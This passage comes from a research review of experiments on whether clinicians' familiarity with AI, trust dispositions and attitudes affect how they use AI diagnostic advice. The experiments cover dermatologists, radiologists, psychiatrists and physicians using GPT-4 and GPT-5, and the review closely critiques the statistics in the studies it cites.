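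Vodrahalli and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared dermatologists by years in practice. Those with more experience were less likely to change an answer, but when they did, they moved about as far as anyone else. The researchers also asked about exposure to AI in everyday life, which is closer to this report's question than anything Küper measured. The odds of changing an answer were about 3.3 times as high with greater exposure, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 39. The estimate also includes some dermatologists who were told that the advice came from other people. With 37 participants, the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of everyday experience with AI.

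### Trusting dispositions and wrong advice

Dermatologists with a more trusting disposition were more likely to accept AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. For each extra point of propensity to trust, relative AI reliance went up by 2.5 percentage points and relative self-reliance went down by 3.0. In Berger and colleagues' terms, trusting dermatologists had a different response bias but no better discrimination.

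If all 223 dermatologists had been one point more trusting, these effects imply that they would have corrected about 35 more wrong answers and changed about 17 more right answers to wrong ones. That is a net gain of 18 correct answers out of 5,352, or a third of a percentage point. Accuracy would have risen only because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, and with a worse AI it would have fallen. So propensity to trust can predict how often dermatologists follow AI advice while barely predicting their accuracy.

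The confidence intervals are too wide to show whether the disposition affects responses to correct advice more than responses to wrong advice, partly because each dermatologist's scores depend on very few lesions. On average, a participant had about six chances to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer, and only two or three to resist wrong advice. Even if all 223 participants had the same 10% chance of accepting correct advice each time, about half would have scored zero. That much noise would weaken any correlation with personality.

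### Errors in the printed statistics

Trust in the system explained 5.8% of the variance in the weight of advice. The article gives far higher figures for the two appropriateness scores, 24.1% for relative AI reliance and 21% for relative self-reliance, and its discussion repeats that trust explained up to 24.1% of reliance behaviour. These figures do not fit the F values printed beside them. For a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained is F / (F + residual degrees of freedom):

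relative AI reliance: 13.9 / (13.9 + 222) ≈ 0.06

relative self-reliance: 10.2 / (10.2 + 222) ≈ 0.04

The square roots of these shares are 0.24 and 0.21, so the article almost certainly reports correlations as if they were percentages of variance. The correct figures are about 6% and 4%, which also fit better with other research. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation and found that people who trust it more do not necessarily depend on it more.

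The article also misreports the effect size for the gain in accuracy. It gives Cohen's d, the gain divided by its standard deviation, as 4.5, but the t value of 3.3 implies 3.3 / √223, or about 0.2, a small effect. The standard deviation of the gain was 4.5 percentage points, so that number was probably reported as d by mistake. These errors don't change which results are significant, but a reader who quotes the printed figures would greatly overstate both the role of trust and the benefit of the AI.

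### The abandoned model and the order of the questions

Küper had preregistered a structural equation model to estimate the links among all the characteristics and reliance together, but it fitted poorly by two of four criteria. One of these, the root mean square error of approximation, was 0.15, above the limit of 0.08. (The printed chi-squared of 12.3 on 5 degrees of freedom implies about 0.08, so the misfit may have been milder.) Küper reports replacing the model with a separate mediation analysis for each characteristic. These analyses don't adjust for the other characteristics, so they can't show how much propensity to trust adds after accounting for years of experience. They were also chosen after seeing the data, so the results are more exploratory than the preregistration would suggest.

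The order of the questions is a bigger problem for the claim that disposition affects trust and trust affects reliance. The article does not state the order, but the trust items refer to the AI that participants had already used, so participants must have answered them after judging the lesions. The disposition questionnaires are in the same part of the survey, so participants very probably answered those afterward too.

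Trust measured at that point may be a result of reliance, since a dermatologist who has just moved the slider toward the AI's answer several times may report trusting it partly for that reason. If reliance and a trusting disposition both raised reported trust, a mediation analysis would produce a positive indirect effect even if disposition had no effect on reliance, because trust would correlate with both. The questionnaires for propensity to trust and trust in the system are also similar. Someone who has just agreed that "Technology is reliable" is likely to agree with "I believe in the system" a few minutes later. The questionnaires for affinity for technology and control beliefs include no questions about reliability, which may be one reason why propensity to trust stood out among the dispositions.

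The result for years in dermatology is safer in this respect, since judging 24 lesions cannot change how long someone has practised. For beliefs about AI, Vodrahalli and colleagues provide slight reassurance. They asked some of their lay participants before and after the task whether an AI or an average person would do better at it, and found no systematic change. But an unchanged average could hide a rise in trust in AI among people who followed the advice and a fall among those who didn't, which would create a false link between trust and reliance.

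## Radiologists with and without earlier use of AI tools

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists whether they had used AI tools before. They tested whether AI predictions improved accuracy more for those who had than for those who hadn't. They therefore measured how much radiologists benefited from AI, rather than how willing they were to follow it. Küper asked dermatologists how much they liked technology, but not whether they had used AI.

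### Reading X-rays with and without AI

Yu and colleagues analysed data from 140 of the 227 radiologists in a larger experiment, which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture, they estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the patient had it. The AI's advice was also a set of probabilities, from CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays.

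The 140 radiologists came from two of the experiment's three designs. In one, 107 radiologists from companies that read scans remotely each read X-rays from 60 patients once, 30 with AI and 30 without. In the other, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, with and without AI and with and without the patient's clinical history. At least two weeks separated the readings of any one patient. The second design compares a radiologist's judgments of the same X-ray, so differences in difficulty cancel out, but it works only if radiologists forget the AI's earlier predictions. They apparently did, since Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing the AI's prediction in one session did not pull judgments toward it in the next.

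Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. If the specialists' average is 95 and a radiologist says 80, the absolute error is 15 points. The treatment effect is the average error without AI minus the average error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped.

### How much the benefit varied

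Individual treatment effects ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points on a 100-point scale. The effects are small because most patients have few of the 15 findings and radiologists easily give the absent ones a probability near zero, so unaided errors averaged only about 6 to 14 points. Effects ranged from −8.9 to 5.6 on the single question of whether an X-ray was abnormal. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the senior researchers, as saying "some are helped while others are hurt by it".

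Some of the spread in AI's effect across radiologists is due to chance, because each radiologist read a limited number of cases. Yu and colleagues therefore pulled each radiologist's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when the estimate was noisy. They then split the radiologists at the median effect to see how well a perfect predictor could separate them. The upper half gained 0.47 points from AI and the lower half lost 0.36, a gap of 0.83.

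### Earlier use of AI as a predictor

After the experiment, 136 of the radiologists answered a survey about their background, and 73 said they had experience with AI tools. These 73 did not benefit from AI significantly more or less than the other 63. Years of experience and specialisation in chest radiology were not significantly associated with benefit either.

The researchers also combined the three characteristics in a regression. They fitted it to half of the radiologists, used it to predict the benefit for the other half, and then swapped the halves. Radiologists predicted to benefit less actually gained very slightly more (0.091 points) than those predicted to benefit more (0.070 points).

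Each of these estimates has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 points either way, so the difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.45 points, or probably a little less because both groups read many of the same X-rays. The data therefore rule out a gap close to the 0.83 points that a perfect predictor would produce, but these characteristics could still account for a gap half that size. The margin for earlier AI use alone is probably similar, because it also divides the radiologists into two nearly equal groups.

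Earlier AI use was associated with the benefit for only one of the 15 separate findings, oedema (fluid in the lungs; p = 0.009). Yu and colleagues tested three characteristics on each finding. If none of the characteristics mattered and the 45 tests were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one p-value that low.

To allow for testing 15 findings, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. The smallest has to be below 0.05/15, or about 0.003, the second smallest below 0.007 and the third below 0.010. The p-value of 0.009 for oedema would have passed only if at least two others had been near or below it, and no other finding had a p-value below 0.05. The oedema result is therefore best treated as chance unless another experiment repeats it.

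### What the survey question could miss

The analysis took into account only whether radiologists had experience with AI tools, not how much they had. Radiologists also answered the question after the experiment, so some may have counted the tool they had just used. Both problems would make the groups more alike and hide a real difference.

The radiologists without earlier experience weren't really beginners either by the time they read their first case. The training covered how the model worked and how its accuracy compared with that of radiologists, and it included 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. Everyone had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting. Such training may well provide much of what radiologists would learn from earlier use. The result is therefore much less applicable to hospitals that introduce a tool without similar preparation.

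Radiologists' earlier experience may also have been with very different tools. CheXpert gave 15 probabilities and did not show where on the image a problem might be. Someone used to software that marks suspicious spots would have had little practice at weighing a probability such as 35%.

Finally, radiologists were not randomly assigned to use AI in earlier jobs. Those who had used it may have worked for different employers or in a different country from those who hadn't, and either difference could affect how much they benefited from AI. The Vietnamese hospital group, for example, was developing its own AI. Such differences could create a false link between earlier use and benefit, or hide a real one.

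### Skill and regression to the mean

Yu and colleagues also tested whether weaker radiologists gain more from AI, which seems likely because they have more errors to correct. A simple comparison would have appeared to confirm this only because unusually good or bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).

Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, with a true average error of 10 points, and AI makes no difference to either. On the cases they read without AI, one is unlucky and has an error of 12, while the other is lucky and has an error of 8. With AI, both have an error of 10. AI seems to have reduced the first radiologist's error by 2 points and increased the second's by 2, so it appears to help weak readers and harm strong ones.

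Split sampling avoids this problem by measuring skill and benefit on different cases. If the scores of 12 and 8 come from one set of unaided cases, a second unaided set will tend to give about 10 for both radiologists. Comparing that second set with the AI-assisted cases gives a benefit of 10 − 10 = 0 for each, so the false pattern disappears. To use as much of the data as possible, Yu and colleagues calculated the benefit from one unaided case at a time and measured skill on all the radiologist's other unaided cases.

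Without the split, each extra point of unaided error was associated with an extra 0.31 points of benefit (p < 0.001), but this relationship was no longer significant once the split was used.

Luck on particular X-rays does not affect a survey answer about earlier AI use, so the main comparison avoids this problem. But the problem can return if researchers adjust for unaided accuracy measured on the same cases. If AI users are better readers to begin with, an AI user with the same poor unaided score as a non-user was probably unlucky and will do better next time anyway. The adjustment would make that improvement look like an effect of experience with AI.

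Skill may still matter when considered together with calibration. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists using the same kind of split. To measure calibration, Martin converted each probability into a yes-or-no diagnosis and compared accuracy with average confidence. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and 90% confident on average is well calibrated. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with better calibration gained more from AI, by 0.49 percentage points for each standard deviation. Among those with similar calibration, less accurate radiologists gained more, by 0.69 points.

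These results are fairly fragile. Neither was significant when Martin used a list of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample, and the calibration result was also not significant with another common measure of calibration (p = 0.24). If the results hold up, they suggest that radiologists benefit from knowing how far to trust their own judgment. Using AI for years would not necessarily teach them that, especially if nobody tells them which readings were wrong.

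### How following AI more can leave accuracy unchanged

Agarwal and colleagues concentrated on two broad radiological findings. They report that the gap between radiologists' probabilities and the AI's was 18.3% smaller when the radiologists could see the AI's prediction. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because losses on some cases cancelled out gains on others.

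Yu and colleagues' results show the same thing across all 15 findings:

| AI's distance from the specialists' average (points) | Treatment effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

*A positive effect means that radiologists' errors were smaller with AI.*

The AI was within 20 points of the specialists in about 82% of judgments. Those judgments added about 0.56 points (0.82 × 0.68) to the average benefit. The average benefit was only about 0.08 points, so the other 18% must have lowered it by about 0.48 points.

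Suppose that radiologists with earlier AI experience moved twice as far toward the AI's answer on every case as the others did. As long as they did not overshoot the right answer, their gains and losses would both roughly double, and their net benefit would rise from 0.08 to 0.16 points. That difference of 0.08 points is far too small to detect with a margin of 0.45. Yu and colleagues would therefore have found no difference in benefit even if earlier use of AI had strongly affected how much radiologists followed the advice.

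More willingness to follow the AI would also correct only one of the two mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues identify, which is giving the AI's evidence too little weight. An ideal reader who combined the two sources of evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26. They also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. A radiologist who has learned to trust AI might give it more weight and still overestimate the value of that agreement.

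Some radiologists gave the AI more weight than others. The 33 radiologists in Vietnam judged the same X-rays with and without AI, so one could test directly whether those with earlier AI experience moved further toward its predictions. The two-week gap between readings would add some noise, since a radiologist may judge an X-ray differently the second time even without advice.

### Agreement with one tool over several years

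Uptake did increase considerably in a hospital system where radiologists used the same AI tool for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists reading CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these detections in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then remained stable.

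This finding concerns experience with the specific tool, which Yu and colleagues' survey question did not cover. It measures agreement, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the decline could mean either that radiologists learned the alerts were usually right or that they stopped questioning them. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced. The developer also improved the tool's interface during these years, which may explain some of the change.

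The radiologists still differed widely after five years of using the AI. Some rejected half of the clots it detected, while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about 26% of the alerts to inspect them agreed with 91% of the detections, compared with 81% both for those who inspected about 8% of alerts and for those who inspected about 45%. The group that inspected 8% may have been bypassing the tool, while the group that inspected 45% may have been sceptical and checking it closely. A simple measure of how much someone uses an AI tool could therefore put these two groups at opposite ends of the scale, even though they rejected its advice equally often.

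## Familiarity with machine learning and chatbots in treatment and diagnosis decisions

The survey of radiologists recorded only whether they had used AI tools. In several experiments with written patient cases, doctors reported how familiar they felt with AI or how often they had used it, though the wording of the question varied. The earliest of these experiments found a very large difference in how often doctors followed AI advice, depending on whether they were familiar with AI.

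### Antidepressants and self-rated familiarity

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients with depression. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that seemed to come from a machine-learning model but was written by the researchers. Eight of the recommendations were for a drug that a panel of five specialists considered a best choice for the patient, and four were for one the panel considered a poor choice. Each drug a clinician chose scored 1, 0.5 or 0, according to the panel's ratings.

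The advice did not help overall, as clinicians averaged 0.357 without it and 0.356 with it. Correct recommendations raised the average to 0.384, which was not a significant change, while incorrect ones lowered it to 0.299.

Clinicians also rated their familiarity with machine learning on a five-point scale from "not at all familiar" to "extremely familiar". This measures self-rated knowledge of AI, although the article's discussion treats it as experience. The 40 clinicians who were not at all familiar chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while the 45 who were extremely familiar chose it 5% of the time. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful (r = 0.317). They were also more confident in their choices (r = 0.129) and less accurate (r = −0.188).

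The reported p-values, all below 0.0001, are too small. With 220 people, a correlation of 0.129 would have a p-value of about 0.06, so the analysis must have treated each clinician's repeated answers as independent. The other two correlations would still be significant with a sample of 220.

The 5% figure is too low to reflect sensible scepticism or appropriate reliance by clinicians who understand machine learning. It amounts to 0.6 of the 12 recommendations per person. Jacobs and colleagues do not report agreement separately for correct and incorrect advice, but even if every recommendation these clinicians followed was correct, they followed only 0.6 of the eight correct ones, or 7.5%.

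Clinicians did equally well on average with and without the advice, so ignoring it does not easily explain the lower accuracy either. The very familiar clinicians may have chosen worse drugs in every case, including the five without advice. Their 5% agreement is close to the 4% expected from picking at random among the 24 antidepressants the panel rated.

Some of these participants may therefore not have been paying attention. The researchers recruited through social media over two days and gave each participant a $20 gift card. Someone who rushed through the survey choosing high ratings would report high familiarity, high confidence and very helpful advice, and would also choose poor drugs that rarely matched the recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues found this pattern, but it could also have arisen among careful clinicians who overrated both their knowledge of machine learning and their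 prescribing. Breaking down the drug choices in the five unaided cases by familiarity would help show whether the advice contributed to the pattern.

### A survey that randomised doctors three times

A Stanford team ran a larger experiment with 420 family and internal medicine physicians between May 2023 and January 2024. They drew a random sample of 10,000 from a national list of physicians, which makes careless or ineligible participants less likely, although only about 5% responded. Only three of the 420 (0.7%) called themselves extremely familiar with AI, compared with 20% of the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment four years earlier. The top answer to the Stanford question was more demanding because it included being able to explain in detail how AI works, but the gap is still another reason to doubt the earlier self-ratings.

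The protocol, Kim (2024), in *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, explains the unusual design. Most vignette studies assign each participant a complete scenario at the start. Here, the software assigned the scenario in three steps and asked questions after each:

1. The physician read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and said whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for an ADHD assessment.
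2. The physician read either five or ten sentences about a fictional AI tool called MedAssist. The longer version added where the developers had trained it, on what data and how accurate it was.
3. The physician saw MedAssist's output, which either recommended treatment (or referral) or did not, and made a final decision.

Because the physicians committed to an initial view before the third step, the researchers could compare how different advice affected physicians who shared that view. To keep the groups receiving different advice similar in size, the software used a biased coin. If one version of the next step had gone to fewer people, the next physician had a two-thirds chance of getting that version.

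Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, report how often physicians changed their minds:

| Initial view of the patient | AI recommendation | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | Treat or refer | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Not a good candidate | Do not treat or refer | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Good candidate | Do not treat or refer | 39 of 181 (22%) |
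| Good candidate | Treat or refer | 8 of 176 (5%) |

*The counts follow from the article's percentages and confidence intervals.*

Some physicians changed their decision even when the AI agreed with them, partly because the first question had five answers and the last had only two. Subtracting those changes leaves an effect of about 48 percentage points for advice to treat and 17 for advice not to treat. The first figure is uncertain because only 63 physicians initially thought the patient was a poor candidate. The experiment had no correct answer, so it measures how much physicians followed the advice but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

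These data could show whether physicians with earlier exposure to AI were more or less likely to change their minds. Of the 211 physicians who received advice that contradicted their first view, 59 switched. If a quarter of the 211 had earlier exposure, the difference in switching rates between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That would be precise enough to detect a gap half as large as the one Jacobs and colleagues found.

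Ryan and colleagues did not make this comparison and included familiarity only in an exploratory analysis of what they call fidelity. The article's text gives no estimate for familiarity. To calculate fidelity, they took each physician's final decision, reversed it if the physician said it would have been different without the AI, and checked whether the result matched the physician's initial view. This method relies on physicians knowing how much the AI influenced them, and many apparently did not know. Of the 30 who first thought the patient was a poor candidate and then saw advice to treat, 20 changed their decision, but only eight said they would have decided differently without the AI.

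### Prior exposure, confidence and perceived benefit

In a second analysis of the same 420 physicians, *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested prior exposure to AI directly. They counted physicians as exposed if they had used AI in research (37 physicians), had used it in clinical practice (80), or felt able to explain at least partially how it works (49). These groups overlap to an unknown degree, so between 80 and 166 physicians counted as exposed. This definition can include physicians who have read about AI but never used it, and it omits private use, so a physician who used ChatGPT every evening at home might not count as exposed.

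| Statement rated from 1 to 5 | Difference with prior exposure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident in this decision" | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.20 |
| MedAssist improved my confidence in my final decision | 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.52 |
| MedAssist improved the care I could provide | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.57 |
| The AI result contributed to my final decision | 0.31 | 0.07 to 0.54 |

*The intervals come from the reported coefficients and p-values. Only the statement in quotation marks is verbatim.*

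Exposed physicians gave MedAssist roughly a third of a point more credit than the others did, but they were no more confident in their decisions. They also did not rate it as more trustworthy or say they were more willing to use it in their practice. Kim and colleagues conclude that exposed physicians had a higher opinion of their own work with the AI, but not of the AI itself.

The evidence for the differences in perceived confidence and care is reasonably good. Kim and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-values. The adjusted p-values in the abstract (0.042 and 0.006) are double those in the results (0.021 and 0.003), probably because one pair is two-sided. Both differences are significant by either pair. The evidence on the AI's contribution to the decision is weaker, because this was one of about a dozen exploratory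 outcomes and the researchers did not correct for testing so many.

They had also predicted that exposed physicians would benefit more from the longer description of MedAssist, because they would know how to interpret details about training data and accuracy. They found no sign of this, and the estimate for the statement about improved care was in the opposite direction (−0.225).

Kim and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Jacobs and colleagues. In both experiments, people who were more familiar with AI gave its advice more credit. But Jacobs and colleagues also measured how often clinicians followed the advice, while Kim and colleagues report only what physicians said about its influence. Many physicians in Kim and colleagues' experiment changed their decision without attributing the change to the AI, so agreement that "the AI contributed" is a poor measure of whether they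 followed its advice.

### Earlier ChatGPT use and diagnosis with GPT-4

Doctors have to ask a chatbot for advice before they can follow it, so earlier use could help by teaching them how to ask. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 50 physicians in late 2023. Half could use it through ChatGPT along with their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, while the other half had only those resources. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, listing possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

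Using GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' scores. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The researchers asked how often participants had used the chatbot, with five answers from "never" to "weekly or more", and then combined these into two groups:

| Earlier use of the chatbot | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians without GPT-4 | Effect of GPT-4 on score (95% confidence interval) |
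|---|---|---|---|
| Less than monthly | 16 | 13 | −0.5 points (−8 to 7) |
| More than monthly | 9 | 12 | 5 points (−7 to 16) |

GPT-4 appeared to help regular users 5.5 points more than it helped the others, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −8 to 19. Earlier use might therefore have made no difference, done slight harm or more than doubled any plausible benefit. Only three of the physicians with access to GPT-4 had been using it weekly, too few to show what heavy use does.

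*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that Goh and colleagues did not test their explanations for the disappointing result: poor prompting, attachment to a first diagnosis, and dismissal of correct suggestions. Practice with chatbots could plausibly improve doctors' prompting, but there is less reason to think it would help them let go of a wrong first diagnosis.

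Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, examined one part of the prompting explanation using chat records from this trial and a companion trial. In the companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), which had 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores on treatment questions by 6.5 points. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts, some wrote a summary, and others typed short queries as they would into a search engine. No approach led to higher scores than the others. So if regular users do get more from a chatbot, it is probably not because they give it more of the case.

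Siden and colleagues also interviewed 22 physicians who had worked on cases with GPT-4. Some who had never used a chatbot discovered during the session that they could paste in large amounts of text. Beginners can evidently learn such skills within an hour, which would reduce any advantage of earlier use. Researchers can also teach them beforehand, as Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) did in *From Tool to Teammate* when they demonstrated pasting to all 70 clinicians in their trial. The trial used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own diagnoses with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% with it, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

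### A newer trial that removed the need for prompting

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants were mostly kidney specialists in France. Clinicians in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, saw a suggestion GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their answer. They didn't have to write prompts, so their earlier chatbot use could affect the result only through how they judged the suggestion.

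Clinicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. Those in the AI group corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis, a relative AI reliance of 48%, compared with 10% among Küper's dermatologists. Only one correct answer became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The article divides this by 69, which appears to be the number of all initially correct answers in the AI group, including those for which GPT-5 was also right, so the result does not measure relative self-reliance.

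Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in the benefit of AI by how often clinicians used language models, or by how confident they were in AI:

| Earlier use of language models | Clinicians with AI | Clinicians without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 21 | 17 |
| Monthly | 13 | 10 |
| Weekly | 13 | 9 |
| Daily | 6 | 8 |

In this trial, accuracy is a fairly good guide to uptake because clinicians gained so much by following correct advice and lost so little by following wrong advice. This was not true of the radiologists, whose gains and losses largely cancelled out. If earlier use strongly affected uptake in this trial, the groups should have differed in how much they benefited, but they were too small to reveal a moderate difference. If clinicians who had never used a language model had 40% of the 178 chances to correct a wrong answer, in line with their share of the AI group,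 the difference between their correction rate and everyone else's would have a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points. The margin would be larger after allowing for each clinician answering several cases. Bentegeac and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof of a uniform benefit.

Trials like this are getting harder to run because so few people have never used a chatbot. In Everett and colleagues' trial, only about six of the 70 clinicians had never used generative AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 65 of the 68 students had already used language models. The other three were all in the group without AI, so the trial cannot estimate how much AI helps first-time users.

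### How much of this concerns AI in everyday life

Very little of this evidence concerns everyday use. Jacobs and colleagues asked about knowledge of machine learning, and the Stanford team asked about knowledge and professional use. The Goh and Bentegeac teams came closer by asking how often people used chatbots, but their answer categories do not separate private from professional use. A doctor who uses ChatGPT every week to plan holidays would give the same answer as one who uses it every week to check diagnoses.

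Siden and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians, of whom 15 had used chatbots for personal purposes, nine for professional tasks such as teaching or coding, and seven for clinical questions, with some in more than one group. They did not compare the physicians' scores by type of use, and 22 people would be too few for that comparison. Vodrahalli and colleagues related everyday exposure to AI to uptake of its advice in an experiment with 37 dermatologists, but their estimate was too imprecise to be useful. It therefore remains unknown whether doctors who use AI at home are more likely to follow its advice at work.

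### What familiarity might change

Familiarity might teach doctors where AI goes wrong. If so, familiar doctors should reject more wrong advice while still accepting correct advice. None of these experiments tests this well. Jacobs and colleagues did not separate agreement with correct and incorrect recommendations, the Stanford cases had no correct answer, and wrong advice caused only one error in the kidney trial, which left little room for experience to reduce such errors. General familiarity with AI may also not teach doctors the weaknesses of a particular tool. Jacobs and colleagues told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, so nobody could learn the weaknesses of any one model. Doctors who repeatedly use a single tool, such as a hospital alert, have a much better chance of learning its weaknesses.

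If familiarity instead makes doctors more comfortable with AI, they should follow more of its advice, right or wrong, and report more comfort and trust. The 5% agreement among very familiar clinicians, taken at face value, contradicts this prediction. Kim and colleagues' results only partly support it. Exposed physicians were more likely to say that the AI had contributed to their decision, but they did not rate their trust or comfort any higher.

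A third possibility is that familiarity has no effect itself, and doctors who already like AI are simply more likely to read about it and try it. They would then rate AI advice more favourably without necessarily following it more, which fits the ratings in both experiments. However, they would presumably also be more willing to use MedAssist, and exposed physicians were not.

The Stanford data could help separate the effect of exposure from existing enthusiasm. According to Kim's protocol, physicians answered 11 questions about their attitudes toward AI in medicine before they saw the patient. If the link between exposure and favourable ratings disappeared after adjusting for those answers, enthusiasm would be the more likely explanation. Exposure would be a stronger candidate if the link remained, although physicians who had used AI at work may have differed in other ways, such as having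 employers who had already bought good tools. Kim and colleagues' published models adjust only for the type of decision and the amount of information about the AI.

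## Attitudes, stated trust and the effect of trying a tool

Doctors who were more familiar with AI thought more highly of its advice but did not clearly follow it more. Similarly, clinicians' general attitude toward AI predicts what they say about an AI tool much better than it has so far predicted what they do with its advice.

### Attitudes and trust in a diagnostic assistant

Frank, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Existing Attitudes Toward AI as a Predictor of Clinician Trust*, asked 220 clinicians, students and trainees to complete the ATAI questionnaire and then diagnose six written cases. Participants then saw help from a simulated AI tool and updated their diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the help alone, with a numerical confidence score, or with a written explanation and a citation. Finally, participants completed a questionnaire that gives a total score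 for trust in AI and a narrower score for trust in that tool.

Attitude correlated 0.45 with the total score and 0.33 with trust in the tool. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common:

total trust: 0.45² ≈ 0.20

trust in the tool: 0.33² ≈ 0.11

With about 220 people, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.34 to 0.55 and 0.21 to 0.44, so both correlations are above zero. Participants answered the attitude questions before using the tool, so using it could not have affected their scores, as it could have in Küper's experiment. But the variance shared by attitudes and trust falls by almost half when the trust questions concern only the tool, and some of the remaining shared variance may arise because ATAI and the trust questions have similar wording.

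Neither the confidence score nor the explanation noticeably changed trust or its link with attitude. Yet in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its output increases trust. A short explanation may not provide that understanding, or clinicians may be poor judges of what affects their trust. Frank and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect, because with about 73 people in each group, a difference had to be nearly half a standard deviation for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

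Frank and colleagues suggest that efforts to promote trust may need to address clinicians' attitudes directly. However, they randomised only the transparency features, so something else, such as an earlier disappointment with medical software, could have affected both a participant's attitude and their trust. In that case, changing the attitude might not change the trust.

The most useful data from this experiment may be the diagnoses, which could show whether participants with more positive attitudes toward AI shifted their answers further toward the AI's. The paper is still a preprint, and its abstract reports results for trust but not for changes in diagnosis.

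### Why two questionnaires agree more than a questionnaire and an act

Answers to two questionnaires often agree partly because the same person gave both. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023) review the reasons in *Common Method Bias*. People like to be consistent, so a clinician who has just agreed that AI will benefit humankind may hesitate to call an AI tool untrustworthy. Some people agree with most statements regardless of their content, and a good or bad mood can affect all of someone's answers. A decision about a patient also depends on the test results, the clinician's own first diagnosis and the consequences of a mistake, none of which has much to do with a general opinion of AI.

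Podsakoff and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by comparing correlations from 59 meta-analyses on subjects such as job satisfaction and leadership. When one person rated two favourable qualities, the correlation was on average 1.65 times as high as when different people rated them. If the correlation of 0.33 between attitude and trust in the tool were inflated by the same factor, the corrected value would be 0.33 / 1.65 = 0.20, and attitude would explain 4% of the variance in trust instead of 11%.

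This is only a rough guide, because the ratio varied widely and a colleague's rating is not a record of behaviour. Colleagues may also misjudge a person, which would make the correlations between different people's ratings too low. Podsakoff and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the problem is exaggerated. One source of inflation, the tendency to agree with every statement, probably mattered little in Frank and colleagues' study. Three of the five ATAI statements express fear, so someone who agreed with all five would get a middling score.

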